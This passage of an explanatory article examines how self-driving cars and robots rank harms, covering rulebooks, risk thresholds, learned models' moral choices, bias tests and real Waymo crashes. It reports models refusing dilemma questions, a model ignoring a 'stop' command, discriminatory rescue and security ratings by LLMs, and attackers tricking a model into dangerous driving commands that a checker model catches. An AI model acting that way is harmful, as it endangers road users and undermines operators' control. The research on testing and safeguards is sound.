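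The order should therefore apply to probabilities, and the probabilities have to be accurate. Of every hundred shapes that the system gives a 3% chance of containing a child, about three should contain one. If the system underestimates the chance for small bodies, which, Hölzer notes, are harder for sensors to detect, children will bear the extra risk under any ranking. Treating every unidentified shape as a person would prevent this, but the vehicle would then swerve for plastic bags, and some of those swerves would injure people.

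### Sums and hard limits

Once the harms are defined, the engineer can turn to the planner, the part of the ADS that generates possible paths and chooses one. Iowa State University's *For autonomous robots, not all rules are equal* describes the objections to the usual designs that led Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn, Konstantin Slutsky and Emilio Frazzoli to look for an alternative.

Most planners add up weighted scores for safety, legality, speed and comfort. Suppose the penalty is 10 million points for an injury and 10 for each second of delay. Passing a cyclist closely raises the risk of injury by 1 in 100,000, which adds 100 points, but saves 12 seconds, which removes 120, so the car squeezes past. If the engineer halves the penalty for delay, the car waits behind the cyclist, but it will still squeeze past when doing so saves 25 seconds. Changing the weights moves the point at which the car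 trades safety for time but doesn't remove it. Wongpiromsarn also objects that the single score hides the trade, making it hard to see why the robot acted as it did.

The second complaint is easier to fix, since an engineer can record each part of the sum separately. On the first, Wongpiromsarn thinks safety should be a limit the system never crosses. That goes too far if it covers every small risk, for the same reasons that strict rankings require such large sacrifices when outcomes are uncertain. It is more persuasive about large risks, which no amount of saved time should justify.

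Hard limits can leave the planner with no solution, as Wongpiromsarn also acknowledges. If a pedestrian steps out, the car may have to choose between braking, which might hit the pedestrian, and swerving, which might hit an oncoming car. A constraint that forbids collisions rules out both, so the program finds no solution while the car is still moving. The engineer can add a fallback such as full braking, or replace the constraint with a large penalty for breaking it, but that penalty is just another weight in a sum.

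### Rulebooks

The three researchers address this with a rulebook, a formal set of rules in which some rank above others, some tie and some cannot be compared. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) introduced rulebooks in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* and used them on nuTonomy's self-driving cars.

A rule in this sense is a function r that gives each outcome x a number r(x), which is zero if x satisfies the rule and larger the more x violates it. Because violations come in degrees, the planner can still look for the smallest one when it cannot avoid them all. The rulebook also contains a preorder on the rules, "at least as important as". This means that every rule is at least as important as itself, and that if rule A is at least as important as rule B, and B as rule C, then A is at least as important as C. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome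 y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less.

*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives an example of each relation. Avoiding collisions ranks above using turn signals correctly, staying on the drivable surface ranks equally with respecting the lane's direction, and the safety of property and the safety of animals are incomparable.

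In the following example, the rule for people ranks above the rules for animals and property, which are not ranked against each other. The example also assumes that the outcome of each maneuver is known.

| Maneuver | People injured | Animals hit | Damage in euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Swerve left | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Swerve right | 0 | 0 | 3,000 |

Both swerves are better than braking. Swerving left violates the rule about animals more than braking does, but it violates the higher rule about people less. Neither swerve is better than the other, because each is worse on one rule and they don't differ on any higher rule.

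This gap is deliberate. Slutsky suggests that the law could set the base priorities and let manufacturers add their own, as long as these don't contradict the base. In the example, one manufacturer could rank animals above property and swerve right, and another could rank property above animals and swerve left, but neither could brake. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) cites a proof that designers can always complete a rulebook in this way, and that the best option under the completed order is also a best option under the original. A regulator that agreed with the Commission about dogs could add that priority to the base.

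Tied rules, like incomparable ones, can leave the choice between two paths unresolved. If the rules against leaving the drivable surface and entering an oncoming lane are tied, they don't determine whether it is better to go a meter off the surface or a meter into the oncoming lane. The designer has to merge the tied rules, either by adding their scores or by using the worse of the two. A rulebook can therefore still contain weighted sums between rules of equal importance.

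The division of labor is attractive, but it gives manufacturers more freedom than it appears to, because a base order ranks the rules without defining how to measure a violation. In the university's article, Slutsky imagines a law whose top priority is to "avoid harming humans or property". A manufacturer could comply with this law while measuring a dented door and a broken leg on the same scale. To put people first, a law would have to use separate rules for harm to people and harm to property, and define how to measure an injury.

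### One ranking, four maneuvers

The original rulebooks applied only to outcomes that had already happened. To use one for planning, Wongpiromsarn gives each rule a risk measure ρ, which turns the possible violations into one number, and a threshold γ. A maneuver's score on the rule is the larger of ρ − γ and zero, so all risks up to the threshold count as equally acceptable. Because the threshold applies to each maneuver separately, not to the difference between two maneuvers, it avoids the circular rankings that can arise when a planner treats close risks as ties.

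Wongpiromsarn's example is a car traveling at 15 meters a second (54 kilometers an hour) toward a group of people on the sidewalk, 25 meters ahead. Someone might trip into the road. Others want to cross, and may take a slowing car as a sign that they can go. The collision score is the square of the speed at impact.

| Maneuver | Chance that someone steps out | Collision score if so | Average score |
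|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 |
| Slow down gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 |
| Brake hard to a stop | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Keep going, one meter to the side | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |

Avoiding collisions ranks first, followed by keeping to the lane. Traffic flow and passenger comfort come last, and the rulebook does not rank them against each other. If the designer tolerates a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision, the car keeps going. If the designer tolerates slightly less, the car moves over if the threshold for the lane rule permits a deviation of one meter, and stops hard if it does not. The car slows gently if the designer considers only the worst case and accepts a collision score of 200, which corresponds to an impact at about 50 kilometers an hour. The rulebook allows that threshold, although nobody should accept it.

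The rules keep the same ranking throughout, but each of the four maneuvers comes out best under some setting. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no choice is universally best. This matters in practice for regulators, because the public would learn very little about what the car will do from an order published without the risk measures and thresholds.

Thresholds also help least when every maneuver is dangerous. They let lower-ranked rules affect the choice when at least one maneuver keeps the risk of injury below the threshold. If none does, the planner goes back to minimizing the excess risk, and the smallest difference in risk again outweighs any amount of property damage. A designer who wants property to count in such emergencies needs a weighted sum or a capped one for those cases.

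### The planners in simulation

Wongpiromsarn, Slutsky and Frazzoli published their full method in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* in February 2026. According to Iowa State University, Wongpiromsarn reports that the algorithms efficiently produced plans that respected complex priorities, and that the algorithms outperformed standard planning methods where those methods fail.

Wongpiromsarn's September paper on optimal control applies a rulebook to a simulated highway merge, in which a car has five seconds to move into a gap between two others. Avoiding a collision with either of them ranks first, followed by not making the rear driver brake hard, keeping a three-second distance, and comfort. Some simulated drivers respond promptly to the merging car, and others respond late, weakly or not at all. For the first three rules, the paper measures risk as the average violation in the worst cases,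 known as conditional value at risk, so a rare but terrible outcome still has a large effect on the result.

Eight numbers describe each path the car could take. The program divides the range of possible paths into boxes and tests the path at the center of each. It works out how good or bad the other paths in the box could be, using a limit on how quickly risk can change from one path to the next. It discards boxes that cannot contain the best path, splits the others and repeats this for each rule in turn. It can stop at any moment with a usable path and a bound on how far that path is from the best. This guarantee depends on the limit, which Wongpiromsarn estimated from a sample of paths and increased to be safe.

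The starting path already met the collision threshold, so the program spent almost no time on that rule. It reduced the rear driver's braking to an acceptable level in less than a millisecond and found its final path within 22 milliseconds, under a 50-millisecond limit. That is fast enough for a moving car, but these times exclude the simulations of the other drivers, which the program used about 370 times. Wongpiromsarn notes that in practice a neural network usually replaces such simulations. A learned model would then estimate the dangers, and the written order would only rank them.

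The distance rule in this test requires three seconds but allows a shortfall of up to two. The collision rule measures how far the outlines of two cars overlap, and allows an overlap of 1.5 centimeters, averaged over the worst cases. In the example with the pedestrians, the same researcher measured collisions by the square of the impact speed. Both are defensible ways to score "avoid collisions", but the overlap is a weak indicator of how badly anyone would be hurt.

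*Lexicographic Descent*, by Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues, deals with a different problem, which is that planners can get stuck at a mediocre path. They usually search by making small improvements, and stop when no small change helps. The standard way to follow a strict order is to find the paths that do best on the top rule, choose among those by the second, and continue down the list. A planner that does this gets stuck more easily because it ignores the lower rules while it works on the top one.

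Their method keeps all the rules in one weighted sum and gradually shifts the weight toward the higher-ranked ones. In a simple mathematical test with 10,000 random starting points, shifting the weights quickly imposed the strict order too early, and the program found the best solution under that order from only 2.5% of the starting points. With slower schedules, it succeeded from 73.5% and 100%.

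They then compared the method with the standard one on 150 recorded traffic scenes from Waymo, the driverless-taxi company. Avoiding collisions ranked first, followed by staying on the correct side of the road, obeying the speed limit, arriving on time and keeping to the lane. The two methods tied in 117 scenes. The new method had lower average violations of all five rules, mainly because the standard method failed badly in a few scenes, including two in which the car left the road and stopped.

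A harder set had 15 variants of one scene, in which another car cuts in and brakes to join a traffic jam. The new method changed into the free lane in 14 of them and did better overall in 13, while the standard method always stayed behind the jam. But the new method's average score on the collision rule was worse, at 0.0038 against 0.00006. Most of the difference must come from the two variants it lost, because the researchers treated scores within 0.001 of each other as equal. The rule also penalizes passing too close, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a crash. Still, a strict order applied to these averages would favor the standard method, regardless of the delay.

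The winning planner was not very strict either. Under its weight formula, by the end of each planning step the top rule counts for only about 2.2 times as much as the second and 22 times as much as the last. The order would become strict only after infinitely many steps, and the planner stops at 480. These results are therefore better evidence for a weighted sum with well-chosen weights than for lexical priority.

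### Weighing principles instead of harms

A ranking of people, animals and property doesn't help when every path endangers only people. Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp published a planner for such cases in 2023 and ran it on 2,000 simulated scenarios. The planner combines five principles: reducing the total risk, giving priority to whoever is worst off, treating people equally, considering who is responsible for the danger, and keeping every risk below a maximum.

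The principles can conflict. Suppose one path exposes three people to a 3% risk each, and another exposes one of them to 8% and the others to none. The second path has the lower total risk, 8 percentage points against 9, but the first is better for the worst-off person and spreads the risk more equally. A strict order that put total risk first would choose the second path. If the planner instead adds the total risk to the highest individual risk and picks the lower score, it chooses the first path, which scores 12 against 16. Weighing the principles seems right here, because none of them is important enough to override the others for the sake of one percentage point. But the designer again has to choose the weights, and these are harder to explain to the public than "people before property".

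Evans and colleagues propose a more flexible approach called Ethical Valence Theory. Everyone on or near the road has a claim to safety from the vehicle. In ordinary driving, the vehicle can satisfy all these claims at once, so it needs no ethical rule beyond good engineering. When it can't, a decision rule determines whose claim the vehicle leaves unmet. Evans and colleagues want designers to be able to try out several moral positions and see which behavior the public accepts, and they do not argue for one correct rule.

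Their examples include always putting child pedestrians before the safety of passengers, and always favoring the most vulnerable road user in an unavoidable collision. The first would conflict with the German and European ban on weighing lives by age. The second fits European law better, since the regulation calls for the system to take vulnerability into account, but a manufacturer would have to define vulnerability without using age as a proxy. A planner that accepts many moral positions is useful for research, but a city still has to choose one before deploying the vehicle.

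### Where the probabilities come from

All these planners depend on figures that researchers can assume in a simulation. In the example with the people on the sidewalk, slowing gently looks almost eight times as dangerous as keeping going, because Wongpiromsarn assumes a 0.9% chance that someone will take any slowing as an invitation to cross. If that chance were below about 0.03%, slowing gently would be safer. The real figure probably differs between a school street and a business district, and changes as people get used to driverless cars. If an engineer copied the 0.9% figure, the car would follow its published order and drive past a school at full speed, even if slowing were safer there.

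The behavior of other road users is also simplified. In the tests on Waymo's scenes, the other cars repeated their recorded movements whatever the automated car did, so no driver braked to let it in or sped up to keep it out. The drivers in the highway merge did react, but according to formulas that Wongpiromsarn wrote.

None of these driving tests forced the planner to choose whom or what to hit. Penlington and colleagues selected scenes in which the recorded car had satisfied the three most important rules, and in the cut-in scene a car could satisfy all three by stopping or changing lanes. The merge began with a path whose collision risk was already acceptable. The results show that planners can quickly apply an order to ordinary conflicts, such as arriving late or leaving the lane. They did not test whether planners would find the least harmful path half a second before an unavoidable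 crash, with a blurred image and a wet road.

Wongpiromsarn suggests having several planners, some of them learned, each propose a path, and using a rulebook to pick the best. This would put the order of harms in a small program that an inspector can read, and leave the driving to models that are better at it. The rulebook could also help investigators who know what happened in a crash check whether the vehicle followed its priorities. But it can only choose among the paths it receives. If every learned planner tends to brake in its lane, the rulebook will never receive the path that swerves into the empty shop, so it can't choose that path even though it puts people before property.

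## What tests of learned judgment show

In many newer robots and automated cars, a trained model both proposes movements and chooses among them. Nobody has written down its priorities, so researchers have to infer them from its training and its behavior in tests.

### How a model comes to have priorities

Developers teach a driving model to imitate people by adjusting it until its predicted paths match those of recorded drivers. They usually measure the mismatch in meters, so an error of one meter toward a cyclist counts the same as an error of one meter toward a hedge. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also compares planners' collision rates. On one standard set of recorded drives, a 2023 planner stayed much closer to the human path than a 2022 planner (an average error of 0.37 meters against 0.69) but had a slightly higher collision rate (0.14% against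 0.12%).

In reinforcement learning, the model tries maneuvers, usually in simulation, and receives points for good results and penalties for bad ones. Each penalty is one term in a weighted sum. Increasing it therefore changes when the model trades safety for time, as it does in a hand-coded planner, but does not turn the sum into a strict ranking.

The designer also has to decide what to penalize. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) compared three driving policies on the same simulated routes. The policy with the fewest collisions had 0.13 per trip, with an average impact speed of 4.6 kilometers an hour. Another had 0.20 per trip, but its impacts averaged only 0.7 kilometers an hour because it had almost stopped before contact. A fixed penalty per collision would favor the first policy, while a penalty that grew with impact speed would favor the second. Neither policy is ready for real streets, since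 even the most successful of the three completed only half its trips.

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the penalty with a constraint. The robot is trained to earn as much reward as it can while keeping its expected safety cost below a limit. This resembles a risk threshold and has the same weakness, since training gives the robot no reward for reducing a safety cost that is already under the limit.

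Robots that use language models also inherit attitudes from text. Google DeepMind based its robot reasoning model on Gemini 3.5 Flash and trained it on the Gemini 3.5 data plus additional tasks about the physical world, according to the model card *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026). The model therefore starts with whatever attitudes toward dogs, old people and property it learned from a vast amount of writing, and the robot's manufacturer did not choose them. In the card, Google DeepMind tells customers not to use the model for safety-critical work, including transportation.

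### Moral Machine dilemmas for language models

The easiest way to look for such views is to describe a dilemma and ask the model to choose. *SimBench* (2025) prints a typical question, in which a car's brakes have failed. The car can drive on and kill a woman, a boy and a girl at a crossing, or swerve into a barrier and kill its passengers, a woman and two elderly people. The instructions tell the model that it is a user of the Moral Machine website, so a good score shows that it can predict people's answers, which it could do without sharing their priorities. Some models at first refused to answer such questions. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports frequent refusals and attributes them to the models' safety training.

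*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) reports the largest comparison, which tested 75 versions of language models on up to 10,000 scenarios each. Takemoto calculated how much each of the Moral Machine's nine features, such as age or the number of victims, shifted a model's choices, then measured the distance between these nine numbers and the averages for the website's human visitors. The distance shrank with the number of parameters S roughly as S^−0.10, so a model ten times as large was about 21% closer to the human averages. Size accounted for half of the variation between models. Models that reasoned at length before answering were also closer, especially the small ones.

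Takemoto describes this as better alignment with human preferences, but the visitors' averages are a questionable target. Visitors favored young characters over old ones by 49 percentage points, whereas German law forbids automated vehicles from weighting people by age. A model that followed the law would differ from the visitors by 0.49 on age alone, and by more because it ignored sex and status, so it would appear badly aligned for treating people equally.

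The answers also depend on the wording. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) tested four OpenAI models on several versions of two classic dilemmas. In the trolley problem, all four almost always chose to save the larger group under some wordings. Under others, some models refused or answered inconsistently, and the models that reasoned before answering were more consistent. In the footbridge dilemma, someone can stop the trolley only by pushing a person into its path. When the prompt described the scene, models that reasoned before answering accepted this in 43% to 71% of responses, and the other models never did. With the wording from an earlier study, this difference was only about a tenth as large, perhaps because that wording triggered refusals. A regulator who tested a model with a single prompt could therefore badly misjudge its priorities.

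### Whether the choices form a ranking at all

A model might still have a stable order of harms that these effects obscure. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this by showing five models pairs of short stories and having them choose the worse story in each pair. Each story described one of seven kinds of moral violation, such as physical harm, unfairness or disloyalty. The study used six sets of stories at different levels of severity and presented each pair in both orders.

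Choices can come from a ranking only if they are transitive, meaning that they never go in a circle, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. A planner's choices can go in a circle when it treats close risks as ties. A strict order and a weighted sum both produce transitive choices, so a model whose choices go in a circle is following neither.

Testing five models on six sets in two story orders gave 60 cases. In 36 of them, a single ranking agreed with the model's preference at least half the time for every pair. Only 8 cases met a threshold of nine-tenths. Swapping the order of the stories changed the ranking, or the way the choices violated it, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, the model Grok moved physical harm from the top of the list of wrongs to second from the bottom after the swap.

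When Wasson and colleagues pooled each model's answers, averaging hid inconsistencies between the separate sets. Four of the five models seemed to share a sensible ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the mildest. But for three of them, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the pooled ranking matched none of the rankings in the separate sets. Takemoto's distances are also averages over thousands of scenarios, so they can't show whether a model would treat two similar accidents alike.

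The researchers read the probabilities of the first word of each answer with reasoning switched off, and the models might have been more consistent with it on. Even without reasoning, GPT-5.2 was much more consistent than the rest, with a single ranking in 10 of its 12 cases. People's moral choices also change with the order of the options, but it would be hard to defend a vehicle that protects the pedestrian or the shopfront depending on which its software lists first.

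Developers can reduce this kind of instability fairly easily. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), reversing the options flipped a model's verdict in 14.3% of ambiguous scenarios. Training the model to argue moral questions lowered this to 6.6%, and putting four well-chosen examples in the prompt of the model without that training lowered it to 2.1%. But the training made the model more consistent without doing much to correct a worse fault, the tendency to side with whoever was telling the story, which fell only from 45.3% to 44.0%.

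Telling a model which moral theory to use does not guarantee consistency either. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) kept the scenario and the theory fixed across closely related cases and found inconsistency rates as high as 78%, although it used only a few scenarios. Models also give varying answers to identical questions. When *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) asked 19 model configurations the same healthcare questions ten times each, the typical model gave its most common answer 63% to 84% of the time, depending on the question. The answers were ratings on five- and seven-point scales, so many of the changes may have been small.

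Ten repetitions are far too few for a safety claim. If a model gives the right answer ten times out of ten, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. After 100 flawless answers, it could still be as high as 3%, or 30 wrong choices a day in a fleet that has 1,000 such encounters daily. To show that failures are rarer than 1 in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 flawless trials that resemble what the vehicle meets on the road.

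### Robot constitutions and the ASIMOV tests

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, on which Sermanet and colleagues tested Asimov's laws, covers more ordinary dangers. To build its picture questions, they took photographs of homes and offices, used one model to suggest a hazard, such as a small child beside the robot, and used another to add it to the picture.

Most of the benchmark's questions, such as those about leaving a lit stove unattended, do not involve a conflict between harms. A separate set covers dilemmas, but people had labeled only 188 of its questions, many of which came from science fiction. The benchmark is therefore better evidence that a model recognizes danger than that it ranks dangers correctly.

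Sermanet and colleagues compared 339 texts as robot constitutions, some written by people and most by models. In one condition, the model was also told that its sense of good and bad was reversed but that it must still obey its constitution. This condition imitates a robot whose model is malicious or compromised. The following results are for Gemini 1.5 Pro across the whole benchmark.

| Constitution | Length in characters | Agreement with people | Agreement with reversed values |
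|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| "Most Humans", a two-line principle | 77 | 85.0% | 66.8% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| "Good Person", a principle amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 128 rules generated from images | 12,520 | 85.6% | 63.4% |
| 128 rules generated from science fiction | 17,413 | 83.9% | 79.6% |
| The image rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

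Detail did not help a well-behaved model, which did slightly better with the "Good Person" text than with a constitution as long as a short novel. Detail helped more when the model's values were reversed, because a model can follow a rule such as "do not leave the fenced area" without judging what is good. But even then, length alone was not enough. The 128 image rules did worse than the two-line principle until the researchers had a model look for cases where a rule failed and rewrite the rule to cover them. Testing rules against difficult cases seems to matter more than having many rules.

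On the questions drawn from hospital injury reports, a constitution of six rules did best, raising Gemini's agreement from 89.7% to 94.7%. People had labeled 163 of these questions, so the gain was about eight answers. The model without a constitution also answered a vaguer question, as in the comparison with Asimov's laws.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents the second version of the benchmark, which tests more of the abilities a robot needs. The best models of September 2025 identified the likely injury in a written scene 92.3% of the time on average. They were worse at judging how an action would change the risk, with a top score of 74%. GPT-5's accuracy in recognizing risks was 40% lower for short videos than for text, and Claude Opus 4.1's was 27% lower.

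In one part of the test, the model receives a written rule about the robot's body, such as a 20-kilogram lifting limit, and must point to the objects in a picture that the robot may handle. Models pointed to at least one forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Some of these errors must come from misjudging the objects, such as their weight, rather than disregarding the rule, but the robot would strain its arm either way. Jindal and colleagues then trained a robot model on 200 examples, with a penalty for every forbidden object it pointed to. It broke the rules less often than any of the major models. Training on a rule can therefore work better than stating it, although the resulting priority again depends on weights.

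Google has since released newer models and harder tests. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether a reasoning model refuses to carry out unsafe steps, recognizes impossible tasks and asks a person when it is unsure. Asking a person is very useful for a household robot but does not help in a collision.

### Who gets worse treatment

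A learned model can also rank people by characteristics that nobody meant it to use. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) studied two models that are now very old, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B. They gave each model the beginning of a sentence in which, for example, a rescue robot assigns a priority to someone. They then compared how probable the model made low, medium and high priority as endings for dozens of descriptions of the person.

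GPT-3.5 gave low rescue priority to people described as white or able-bodied, with a probability of at least 70%. The researchers regard this pattern as mostly positive, since disabled people and minorities are often more vulnerable in disasters, but nobody had asked the model for such a policy. When the robot was a security guard, Mistral rated Palestinian, Muslim and Middle Eastern people as high risks with a probability of at least 70%, while GPT-3.5 gave almost everyone a probability near zero. A company that switched models could change which people its robots rate as high risks without editing any rules. Wording also affected the results, as GPT-3.5 predicted a dirty office when the occupant was described as a "gypsy" but not when the occupant was described as Romani, although the words refer to the same people.

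Newer evidence is mixed. In *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications* (2026), three OpenAI models chose routes for a robot that brought documents to human-resources staff. Over 100 runs, they kept sending it to the same employee, Mary, giving her an unfair share of the work. The researchers suggest that her age, gender and cultural background made her seem more experienced. Swapping the descriptions between employees would test that explanation better. Repeating a trial can therefore reveal a consistent bias as well as inconsistency.

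*FairLens* (2026) tested eight models that interpret images, though not in robots. In hiring, another model judged 21.5% of their answers about older people to be biased, compared with 15.8% for young people. In healthcare, the figures were 8.8% and 5.5%. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026) found that models recognized what people in videos were doing about equally well regardless of who they were. Gemini was right 85.5% of the time for adults under 30 and 83.0% for those over 50. These findings are compatible because a model can recognize what two people are doing equally well and still treat them differently. An inspector would need to test both recognition and treatment by changing one characteristic at a time while keeping the danger the same.

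### Telling the model and checking the model

A written order in the prompt influences a learned model, but the model may not follow it. *Jev with Foresight* (2026) tested language models that controlled a simulated car merging onto a highway, under commands such as "hurry" or "stop", in 500 combinations of scene, command and car. With a separate program that predicted the movements of other traffic, the older GPT-4o-mini had a collision rate of 2.2%. Yet when told to stop, it averaged 20.1 meters a second, about twice its speed when told to drive gently. The newer GPT-6-luna averaged 4.2 meters a second when told to stop and had a collision rate of 0.6%. The newer model obeyed better, but the collision rate alone would not have shown that the older one was ignoring the command to stop.

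A program that can block the model's choice is more dependable. In *Physical Agentic AI* (2026), a language model planned tasks for a crew of robots. Giving it a list of the robots' skills raised the share of its steps that matched a real skill from 51% to 96%. But with the list alone, the planner still passed on 23% of the faulty steps and caught none of eight deliberately planted faults. A version with an enforced check blocked all eight and blocked no valid steps. The test had only eight planted faults, and they were steps that a robot could not properly perform, not choices between victims. Still, this is the best evidence here for the hybrid design, in which a learned model proposes actions and a small fixed program accepts or blocks them.

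The checker can be a second learned model. Sermanet and colleagues tested seven driving situations in which an attacker had already tricked a model into giving a dangerous command, such as hitting a pedestrian. Without a constitution, a separate Gemini model caught five of the seven commands, or all seven when the researchers asked it to reason step by step and reminded it that the situation was real. It also caught all seven under some constitutions, but only five under Anthropic's nine principles, even with the same prompting. Having a second model check the command seems to have helped more than the choice of constitution.

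Developers can place such checks at several points. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) lists RoboGuard, which compares a robot's plan with rules for the setting; Safety Chip, which blocks individual actions that break a rule; and CORE, which filters the commands sent to the motors. In an emergency, a check on the plan would probably come too late. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* recommends combining its action model with a reasoning model to understand danger and low-level controllers to avoid collisions. If the order of harms is written only in the reasoning model's prompt, it may never reach those controllers.

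### From an answer to a movement

Almost all the tests of moral choice give the model the facts, such as that three people will die if the car drives on. A real car has to work out from its sensors whether there are three people at all. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) measured how well ten recent models estimate distances from images. The average error was 0.31 meters for the best model and more than 0.9 meters for several others, including a version of Gemini 4. A model that reliably puts people before property could still hit someone if it overestimated their distance by a meter.

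Time is the other difference. Reasoning brought models closer to human preferences in Takemoto's study and reduced violations in Jindal and colleagues' study, but a car about to hit a pedestrian has perhaps half a second to act. The small, fast models that fit inside a robot generally did worse on the ASIMOV tests. Google reports that Gemini Robotics ER 2 finds the key moment in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with an average error of 0.96 seconds, during which a car going 30 kilometers an hour travels 8 meters.

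The part of the system that answers the question is also often separate from the part that moves the machine. Gemini Robotics ER 2 plans the task, then hands it to an action model that controls the movements. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) describes action models that fail to follow instructions given to them directly but succeed when a reasoning model breaks the task into steps and checks the results. An action model that needs this help to tidy a table is unlikely to apply a written ranking of harms by itself. Its reaction to a sudden obstacle will come from its training on movements, regardless of how the reasoning model would answer a trolley problem.

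*From bits to atoms* calls text-only tests a useful but limited reference, because each action by a robot can immediately change the risks around it. *CARE-Drive* (2026) is a better starting point. It shows a driving model a scene, such as a slow cyclist on a road where passing is illegal, and compares the model's decisions with and without human reasons in the prompt. It then varies the circumstances, such as how soon an oncoming car will arrive or whether the passenger is in a hurry, to see which ones change the decision.

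A similar test could use the delivery vehicle on the shopping street. Researchers would give it the principle "people before property", then vary the pedestrian's risk and the value of the shopfront over thousands of simulated runs. They would have to record the braking and steering of the complete system, because the model that answers questions may be separate from the one that controls the vehicle, which may brake even when the answer was to swerve.

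## What deployed machines have faced

Driverless taxis have now covered hundreds of millions of miles on public streets, enough to check how often they face the hypothetical choices used in surveys and simulations. David Twohig, an automotive expert who used to work at the driverless-taxi company Waymo, thinks they will never face them. He calls the trolley problem for cars a myth, according to Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir*, published in August 2026. He argues that, in theory, an automated car could not get into a situation where it can't prevent the accident.

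### Whether careful driving prevents every dilemma

Companies have made similar claims for a decade. Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem'* (2016) quotes Andrew Chatham, an engineer at Google's parent company, who said its cars had never had to choose between "the baby stroller or the grandmother". Daimler described a "risk-avoiding operating strategy" meant to avoid dilemmas completely, according to Ethics Alarms' *Self-Driving Car Ethics* (2017). The reasoning is that a car that never speeds or gets distracted, and that slows down when its view is blocked, will almost always have room to stop. David Margines, a product manager at Waymo, makes much the same point in Berk (2024), *How Will Self-Driving Cars Learn to Make Life-and-Death Choices?*

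ABC7's *Waymo driverless car avoids crash on 10 Freeway in LA, video shows* (2026) reports that an out-of-control car hit a freeway wall and came to rest in front of a Waymo, which drove around it. Waymo's co-chief executive credited early detection.

But careful driving cannot prevent every dilemma. Roboticists use the term "inevitable collision state" for a situation in which every possible movement ends in a crash. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) explains that the best way to avoid a collision is to stay out of any place, time and path that could lead to one, but that other people's mistakes make this impossible in traffic. Goodall gives the example of an automated vehicle waiting at a red light, boxed in by other cars, while a distracted truck driver approaches from behind.

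Even where a vehicle can make emergencies rarer by slowing down early, choosing its speed means trading safety against travel time. Suppose a child could run out from behind a parked van three meters ahead. A vehicle that takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 meters per second squared can stop in time only if it is going slower than about 20 kilometers an hour. If the child could appear one meter ahead, the limit is about 10. Few cities would want taxis to drive that slowly past every parked van, so someone has to decide how much danger to pedestrians is acceptable for the sake of faster travel.

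### What serious crashes involved

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews the 78 driverless Waymo crashes between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 12 more, another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction, and in another 12 someone ran into a moving one. Two crashes involved no contact with the Waymo, and responsibility was mixed or unclear in the remaining four. The fleet probably drove more than 100 million miles in that time. As the article describes them, none of the crashes involved a car choosing which of two people to hit.

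Twohig is therefore close to right about how rare such choices are. But even if a fleet drives 100 million miles without facing one, the true rate could be as high as 3 per 100 million miles, at 95% confidence. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, so at that rate a fully automated national fleet would face 90,000 of these choices annually.

Crash reports are also a biased sample. If a vehicle avoids a collision without touching anyone or causing a crash elsewhere, there is usually no report, even if it shifted a lot of danger from one person to another.

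### The collision with a child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, a Waymo dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school in Santa Monica, turned into 24th Street and drove north with no one inside at 17 miles an hour (27 kilometers an hour). Five vehicles were waiting in the opposite lane for a stop sign. A nine-year-old girl got out of the fifth and ran between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead, into the Waymo's path. The Waymo braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the curb with minor injuries. This account is preliminary and comes from the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

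Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) adds that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 miles an hour before it hit her. Slowing that much takes about six-tenths of a second at a typical rate for hard braking. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 miles an hour.

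If the imagined human also starts at 17 miles an hour, as "the same situation" suggests, the comparison measures how quickly each driver reacts but leaves out whether a careful person would have been going slower. At 15 miles an hour, with the same braking from the same point, the car would not have reached her. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, and 17² − 6² is 253, just under 16², so the distance in which the car slowed from 17 to 6 miles an hour was enough to stop it from almost 16. The speed limit was 25 at the crash site, but it was 15 in the part of the school zone that ended about 40 feet before it.

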